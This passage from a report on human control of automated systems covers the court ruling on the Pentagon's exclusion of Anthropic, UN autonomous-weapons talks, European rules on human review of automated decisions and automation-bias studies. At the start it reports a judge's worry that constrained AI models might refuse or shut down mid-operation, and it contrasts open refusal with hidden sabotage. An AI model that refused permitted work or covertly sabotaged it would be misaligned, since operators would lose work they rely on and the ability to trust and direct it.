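The other statute covers manipulation by "any person", and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* treats this difference as central. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department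 of War* says the majority also considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

Katsas's concern is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The military can plan around an open refusal, unlike hidden sabotage, though a model that refused unexpectedly during an operation would still be dangerous.

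The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force despite the California ruling, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of the contracts the designation covers (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

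A victory for Anthropic would not change the directive. The Pentagon could still buy a model from a company that allowed all lawful uses and, with the required approvals, build it into a weapon that selects its own targets.

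## Meaningful human control at the United Nations, 2013–2026

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under the usual definition, a person is in the loop even if he presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, with no idea what he is firing at. The group added "meaningful" to exclude such cases, and wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

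The term caught on with governments that had shown little interest in banning autonomous weapons. It let diplomats discuss what people should control without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. Its vagueness allowed delegations with quite different views to support it, but later made it hard to turn into a rule.

### What makes control meaningful

Article 36 and its collaborators later proposed four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable. The user should have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A person should make the judgment, and be able to intervene, in time to affect the result. And someone should be accountable.

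A hypothetical strike shows what these add. Software on a drone above a valley road classifies a truck as a mobile rocket launcher. An officer 40 kilometres away sees a red symbol, the words "launcher, 92 per cent" and a button marked "approve". She has 15 seconds before the truck disappears into a wood. She approves and the drone fires, but the truck was carrying irrigation pipes.

The officer was in the loop, but her control fell short on all four elements. Testers had never shown the software a load of pipes, so nobody could predict how it would classify one. The officer had no picture of the truck. She had fifteen seconds, which was enough time to press the button but not to ask anyone what was on the road. An inquiry could name her as the person who approved the strike, but she could fairly answer that anyone in her position would have done the same.

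In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on theories of free will and moral responsibility to propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the effects.

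One way to check for tracking is to change the facts and see whether the outcome changes. The officer's army has a reason to destroy launchers and a reason to spare farmers. But the drone fires whether the truck carries rockets or pipes, and neither the software nor the officer would notice if a school bus pulled up alongside. The strike therefore does not track the reason to spare civilians. Tracing fails because nobody knew both that the software confused long tubes with rockets and that the army would use it over farmland. An engineer may have known only the first, and the officer knew only the second.

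Suppose instead that a commander who has read the test reports sends the drone for 20 minutes to a stretch of road that farmers have abandoned. Its software breaks off the attack if it detects people or other vehicles nearby, but nobody approves the shot. The strike still comes close to meeting both conditions, because the drone responds to relevant facts and the commander understood what she was releasing. On this account, approving each shot is neither enough for meaningful control nor always necessary. Article 36's version is harder for such a weapon to meet because it requires control over each attack, though one attack can include several shots.

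Both conditions are harder to verify than whether a weapon waits for approval, which an inspector can see, because no test can cover every fact to which a weapon ought to respond. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, warned in its *General statement* (2024) to the UN talks that leaving the matter vague could lead to "performative" or "nominal" control, which would make weapons look lawful without working as a failsafe. It wanted the person in control to understand the context and to be mentally and physically able to question what the system proposed.

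### Would machines obey the law better?

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This makes it difficult for the user to weigh the harm to civilians against the value of the target.

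Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, gave the most serious reply. He argued that machines might one day obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so engineers could program it to hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it might also aim more precisely. Arkin did not claim that existing weapons met that standard, and he described the remaining technical problems as "daunting".

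Critics answer that machines make different mistakes than people do. Image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool them. A weapon could therefore make fewer errors overall than soldiers but still make some that any soldier would avoid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks and a machine does so in 2. If a person with a separate view of the target catches half of the machine's errors, the rate falls to 1 in 100. So if Arkin is right, his argument defeats a ban on machines in targeting, but not a requirement for a competent human check. It does count against a check by someone who sees only what the machine reports, since that person would catch almost nothing and might cause delays. Real error rates would also vary greatly with the setting, and a weapon that outperforms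 soldiers at sea may do much worse in a city.

### Responsibility and dignity

Campaigners also argue that a court could not fairly hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The Stop Killer Robots coalition told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability requires meaningful human control.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks careful deployment largely solves this problem. A conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for what follows. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, adds that a commander may control only the probability of an outcome. This is already true of artillery, since the officer who orders a barrage does not decide where each shell lands.

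This is a good answer for a well-understood weapon in familiar surroundings. It requires the commander to predict with some confidence what the weapon will do, and nobody could do that in the case of the truck. Burri's rule would then imply that the army should not have sent the drone there. To follow her rule, commanders would need predictable technology and accurate information, two of the things Article 36 asked for.

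The argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. If a machine kills a man because sensor data match a profile, nothing in the process can recognise him as a human being whose death matters. Opponents reply that a shell cannot recognise anyone either, that a bomber crew may never think about the people below, and that a soldier who looks at his victim may kill him with contempt. They can add that if machines did kill fewer civilians, requiring humans to do the killing would lead to more civilian deaths.

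The difference between the bomber and the drone is one of degree. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that someone chose the bomber's target, but someone also chose to send the drone. The argument is most persuasive for weapons that hunt people, and it does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, makes a similar distinction. In August 2026 it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC 2026). These include tanks, but not a bridge that becomes a target only because an army is using it.

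### The talks in Geneva, 2014–2025

Governments have debated these arguments mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a standing group of governmental experts.

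By 2019 the group had agreed on a set of guiding principles. One was that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI). It does not specify what a person has to know or do before an attack. In the principles, the group also accepted that the right degree of human involvement depends on the context.

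The ICRC called in May 2021 for binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restrict all others. That December, the convention's Sixth Review Conference failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

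In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would become a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. Some disputes over its wording were about which weapons a future agreement would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most other states feared it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they thought leaving out identification might bring in ordinary guided missiles. Others feared that including identification would make the definition too narrow.

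The draft described the human role as "context-appropriate human control and judgment". In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether a person must always exercise control while the weapon selects and attacks a target, or could sometimes do so beforehand, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Most states accepted the new term but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the law of war already implies a duty of human control and judgment. The United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance for obeying the law, not as legal requirements.

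If Austria is right, an officer who releases a weapon without such control is already breaking the law, and a new agreement would only spell out the duty. On the United States' view, the officer breaks the law only if the attack itself is unlawful, for example because he failed to take feasible precautions.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that afternoon, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

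The agreed elements refer to "control and human judgment", without the words "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept this version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. This needed clarifying because "human" now comes before "judgment" only.

In den Bosch summarised the elements the following week at a preparatory meeting. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said the purpose of control and judgment is "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". This purpose reflects the argument from the law of war and leaves little room for the argument from dignity. The elements also include measures on accountability and on reducing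 risk throughout a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The elements therefore keep some of Article 36's substance, especially its insistence on predictable technology and informed users, but not the word "meaningful".

Before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The description covers a weapon that picks individual objects to attack when the people planning the attack have specified only a class of targets. It does not cover attacks on a specific group of targets that the planners have determined themselves, such as a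 particular formation.

The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction between a formation and a type of target. But under the directive, a drone like Anduril's Altius can count as semi-autonomous if its users always approve the target, whereas a definition based on what the drone is able to do would seem to count it as autonomous.

States that joined the consensus disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye said the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Austria called for the elements to serve as the basis for negotiating one. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia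 and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### American and Russian objections

The United States prefers the standard in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it can vary with the context. One reason to resist "meaningful human control" is that it can suggest a person who intervenes constantly, and Bruun and her co-authors think it does imply this. A strict requirement of this kind might forbid a warship from leaving its close-in gun on automatic during a missile attack, when no sailor could approve each shot in time. The term's supporters could reasonably reply that the captain's decision to switch the gun on is meaningful control, because little else flies at a ship the way a missile does, but they would then be accepting the American point that context matters.

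The American objection also concerns the source of the obligation. If existing law does not require human control as such, a treaty requiring it would place a new limit on American forces. Many of the same attacks would be unlawful with or without the treaty, since attacking civilians is illegal whether a robot or a soldier does it. Existing law is less clear about how much a person must know about a weapon's likely behaviour before releasing it.

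Russia accepts human control in principle. At the September meeting its delegate called it an important means of ensuring compliance with the law of war, but said that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Under the Russian approach, each government would decide what counts as control, so it would be very hard to show that any had failed to exercise it. Austria warned against this kind of patchwork of national interpretations.

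Both countries are developing such weapons, and advocacy groups attribute their position to wanting fewer restrictions, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. That motive is plausible, but it would not make the American argument about context wrong, and most states in the talks accept that argument in some form.

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

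Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought a proposal to start negotiating a treaty to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted the negotiators to finish within a year, according to a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, which was enough to defeat it under the consensus rule.

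Russian objections about procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference was due to finish on 20 November, but the talks ran past 4 a.m. the next day. Disputes over procedure prevented delegates from formally reviewing the convention, which is the purpose of such conferences. Stop Killer Robots complained that many discussions had excluded observers and campaigners.

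The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Delegates agreed on a weaker verb, which English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop".

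The 2021 mandate had also used the word "elaborate", but only for "possible measures". The group has since moved from measures to elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. The instrument's legal force is still undecided, and a single party could still prevent the group from recommending a treaty in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity, according to a second Anews report.

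### The General Assembly's votes

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are. The Assembly adopted the first of these resolutions in December 2023. A second, in 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Delegates there could discuss subjects that the Geneva talks mostly leave aside, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups.

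The General Assembly passed the third resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, and Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain its reversal. The Assembly asked the parties to the convention to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It adopted a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command at the same session.

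In October 2026, a month before the review conference, 163 states supported another resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the committee approved it. According to the ICRC, the resolution calls on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The previous year's milder text had almost the same support.

Supporters could take the negotiations to the Assembly or outside the United Nations, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2025 most states still preferred the Geneva convention, partly because they hoped its expert group would succeed. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could explicitly require meaningful human control without Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined, and those with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

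## Human review of automated decisions in civilian law, 1978–2026

France restricted automated judgments about people 35 years before campaigners began calling for meaningful human control of weapons. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of a bill that became law in January 1978, forbids government offices and private bodies from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of a computer-generated profile. A court, however, may not base such a decision even partly on a profile.

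The drafters of the civilian rules gave their own reasons for requiring human review, and those reasons affect what a reviewer is supposed to do. Although some lawyers now call the civilian rule a right to a "human in the loop", the principle may not have spread to banks and benefit offices from nuclear weapons. The civilian record therefore may not be a trial of the same idea under easier conditions.

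### The French law

In 1974 Le Monde revealed a government plan to link official records through each citizen's identification number, and the outcry led to France's 1978 data protection law. Under its first article, computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Its third article gives people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

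A French employer could therefore consult a computer's personality score when choosing between applicants, but could not reject anyone on the score alone. A judge sentencing a burglar could not use the score at all. When parliament adapted the law to new European rules forty years later, *Amendement no CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated the stricter rule for courts in much the same terms.

The rule for courts is simpler to apply because judges may not use a profile at all, so nobody has to assess how carefully a judge considered one. For everyone else, the law depends on the word "sole", and someone has to decide how much human judgment exempts a decision.

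### Article 15 and the "data shadow"

Before 1995 very few countries copied the French rule. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) cites the first Spanish and Portuguese data-protection laws as examples. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required every member state to grant a similar right. The right covered decisions that significantly affected a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

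The European Commission said in 1990 that the first draft was meant to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias well, and it means the drafters already doubted whether a human reviewer would be enough.

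The Commission's example of a forbidden decision was an employer's rejection of a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. It would have let a bank approve loans automatically, but it called for safeguards when an applicant scored low, such as delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused because it considered consent a poor safeguard when the two sides are not on equal terms, as with a job-seeker and an employer.

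In practice the article did little. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards, because the right disappeared if any of its conditions failed. For instance, it did not cover a withdrawal refused at a cash machine because the account was empty, since checking a balance does not evaluate anyone's character. A person who successfully objected could make the organisation review its criteria, but not change them. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, looked for court cases on the article and found none.

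### European dignity and American objectivity

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares how Europe and the United States came to regulate automated data processing. She argues that European law created a right to human involvement to protect the dignity of the people whose data was processed, while American law encouraged full automation because it treated computers as fair and objective.

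Credit illustrates the difference. Under American federal law, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, but the applicant has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. The rules against discrimination expressly allow statistically sound scoring systems. The American view has some merit, since an applicant's accent can bias a loan officer but doesn't affect a score based only on payment history.

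The EU's data-protection authorities wanted the European rule included in the "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set conditions for sending personal data to the United States. According to Bygrave, the final terms left it out, and the privacy bills then before the Canadian and Australian parliaments contained no similar rule.

### A refused loan under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced Article 15 in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that the drafters of Article 22 had much the same reasons as before, with added concern about technical faults and unfair discrimination. The chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* concludes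 that, as written, Article 22 protects people better than Article 15 did, but questions whether it does so in practice.

The EU's highest court first interpreted the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a German woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it had used and how much each one counted. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

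Her case passes through Article 22 in five steps.

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a consumer applied for a bank loan, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and this was enough.
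4. The decision is then forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scores, because it regulated only their use and not their creation.
5. Where the exception for contracts or consent applies, the person can still demand human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions has to provide at least the same.

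The court was trying to close a loophole. If the lender's refusal were the only decision that counted, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied information, and the lender could say that a member of staff had made the decision. OQ could not have got an explanation from either, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

Explicit consent is now one of the exceptions in the fourth step, although the Commission rejected it in 1992 as a safeguard for job-seekers.

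### When a reviewer counts

An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. The Article 29 Working Party's *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2018), guidance from the EU's national data-protection authorities, rejects such token involvement. According to *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19*, the guidance requires a reviewer inside the organisation who has "the authority and competence to change the decision" and access to all the data.

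That test assumes one organisation and one decision. In 2020 five private companies and three bodies of the British health service worked together on pandemic dashboards for senior officials. *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19* points out that the project did not disclose how much the officials knew about the reliability of its predictions. Such an official may have full authority to depart from a forecast without being competent to judge it.

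The SCHUFA judgment provides another test for a token reviewer, based on what happens after a low score. If a loan officer refuses 196 of the 200 low-scoring applications she receives in a year, the score seems to be deciding the outcome, regardless of who signs the letters. If she asks applicants for payslips and approves 60, the score is clearly not deciding it. Clerks in the Polish job centres almost never rejected the computer's category, so by the court's reasoning the category itself would probably have been a decision.

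The judgment does not give a percentage, and a high rate of agreement would be ambiguous anyway. The officer may be accepting the scores without checking them, or she may have studied all 200 files and found that the scores were nearly always right. To tell which, someone would have to give her some wrong scores and see whether she noticed.

It is also unclear how much a human reviewer at the credit agency could do for someone like OQ. A SCHUFA employee could remove another person's debt from her record but could not give her a loan. An explanation of how the agency used her data may help her more. In a later case, an Austrian customer lost a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit evaluation by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Rödl's *France*, a law firm's note on the ruling, reports that people in his position can demand a concise and accessible explanation of how the company used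 their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that insisting on a human has any general justification and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. This is a strong argument if the purpose is to reduce errors across all applicants, because loan officers make mistakes too. It is weaker as an answer to OQ. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 in every 100 people given a 10 per cent chance of default do default. A system can meet that standard overall even when one woman's file contains a debt she never owed. She needs somebody to look at the file, though it is fair to reply that a good complaints procedure would provide this without any human involvement in the original decision.

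### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human oversight as a matter of product design. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that score credit applicants, sort job applications or assess claims for public benefits. The maker has to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

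- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article tells the organisation that uses the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

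Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to approve each result. A lender could let a program refuse applicants while staff watched and stepped in when something looked wrong, an arrangement called human on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal, so the lender would have to meet one of its exceptions and offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it. Together the two laws cover individual decisions and the system as a whole, but neither guarantees that a person considers every refusal before it goes out.

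The study *Putting a human in the loop* treats both articles as human-in-the-loop policies that expect a person to rely on the computer's output while consistently and thoughtfully analysing it. This is hard to do all day. Unlike most rules on human control, Article 14 acknowledges the difficulty, but making people aware of a bias may do little to remove it.

The Act does require human confirmation before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system. If a camera at a stadium matches a spectator's face to a wanted person's, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match first. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who he claims to be. Like two-person control of nuclear weapons, it guards against one person's carelessness. It is less effective against a misleading photograph, because both people see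 the same image.

The requirement has wide exceptions. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such cameras, and a mistaken match can put an innocent person in a cell overnight, so the second check may be missing where it would be most useful. Defenders of the exception can answer that a patrol looking for a kidnapper may not have time to find a second person to verify the match.

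### The rules in late 2026

Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the GDPR appears to still apply in its original form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to justify automatic refusals, though they would still have to provide human intervention if an applicant requested it. Parliament and the member states do not appear to have adopted the change by December 2026.

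Britain, which had kept Article 22 when it left the EU, has gone further. In 2021 a government task force suggested deleting the article or, if ministers found that too radical, dropping human review of algorithmic decisions (HSF Kramer, 2021). Elizabeth Denham, the departing Information Commissioner, publicly defended human review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by computer alone if they inform the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

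The British act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. This addresses token human review more directly than Article 22 does. But the definition matters less than it would have before, because a firm that can lawfully automate a decision has little reason to pretend that a person made it.

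The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22 for private companies. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance to federal agencies that covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This test is broader than Article 22's "solely", since it can include a decision that a clerk reviews and signs. Agencies must arrange human oversight and, "when appropriate", give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The guidance is executive policy, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and officials can waive its requirements.

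California has moved closer to Europe. Its privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. Under these rules, human review counts only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This standard is very close to the European guidance of 2018. In September 2026 the state also reportedly banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. How much this ban protects workers will depend on whether a manager can satisfy it by confirming the computer's choice in a few seconds.

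### Did the rule come from weapons?

Clear evidence of borrowing from the military would be a drafter citing a weapons rule, or at least a military document, as a model. The French and European drafters gave reasons concerning government files, job applicants, borrowers and human dignity. CIPIL, a law centre at Cambridge University, has indexed the 1995 directive's many drafting papers, and a military precedent may yet turn up among them. But the Commission mentioned no such influence when it explained the article.

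The dates and places also don't fit a migration from nuclear command to civilian law. France had its rule almost ten years before the US Congress required a human decision in some missile defences. Until then, American nuclear rules mainly settled which humans decided. If the civilian rule had grown out of nuclear command, the United States would have been the obvious country to adopt it first, but it still has no general version.

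A more likely source is administrative law, the rules on how officials must treat people when making decisions about them. Bygrave notes that Article 15 resembles those rules more than the rest of data protection law, because it regulates a type of decision rather than the handling of data.

Both fields use the phrase "human in the loop", which came from engineering. Articles 15 and 22 do not mention a loop, and scholars such as Jones applied the phrase to them later. In another article, on the law of automation, Jones openly draws on systems engineers and on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about automation that made its operators' work harder.

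The AI Act is the civilian law most likely to have drawn on the weapons debate. In 2019 the expert group that advised the Commission distinguished human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop systems, terms that Human Rights Watch had applied to weapons in 2012. However, the group defined "on the loop" differently, to include human intervention during design. The evidence that "meaningful" was borrowed is weaker. Campaigners had used it about weapons for several years before data-protection authorities used it about reviewers, but it is an ordinary word, and the GDPR already entitled people to "meaningful information" about automated decisions.

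A 2026 paper, *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, traces the AI Act's oversight requirement to a different source, the EU court's *Ligue des droits humains* ruling, which required human review of automated processing. The ruling can explain only part of the requirement's origin, since the Commission had published its draft of Article 14 in 2021, a year earlier. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

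The evidence therefore suggests that the civilian rule arose independently and that the shared terms came later. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use "human in the loop" for everything from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics. They describe a mistake that lawmakers can make in any of these fields, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker adds a person to do a task that machines do badly and people do well, without asking whether the person will still do it well when the machine does the rest of the work.

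## Evidence on when human approval becomes a formality, 1990s–2026

In the 1990s, as computers in airliners took over detecting faults, psychologists began to test whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Their experiments, and later ones with AI, measured error rates fairly precisely, but mostly among volunteers who faced no consequences for mistakes. The evidence from recent wars concerns decisions that killed people, but much of it comes from unnamed officers and officials.

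### The false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They attributed automation bias to people using a computer's cues as a shortcut. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

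Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before take-off, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system falsely indicated a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than faith in the computer, because pilots who have not been following events closely may assume they have missed something. The pilots may also have thought it much safer to shut down a healthy engine than to leave a burning one running.

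Skitka's *Automation*, written for NASA, describes a later experiment that measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. In it, 80 students performed a simplified flying task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that signaled when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the instruments never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

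On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. An aid can therefore improve overall performance even when its users are poor at catching its mistakes. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, though, this one would stop helping once it was wrong about one time in five.

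The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. This is discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on people being aware that a system can be wrong. Adding a second person does not reliably solve the problem either, since researchers have found both kinds of error in two-person crews.

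### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

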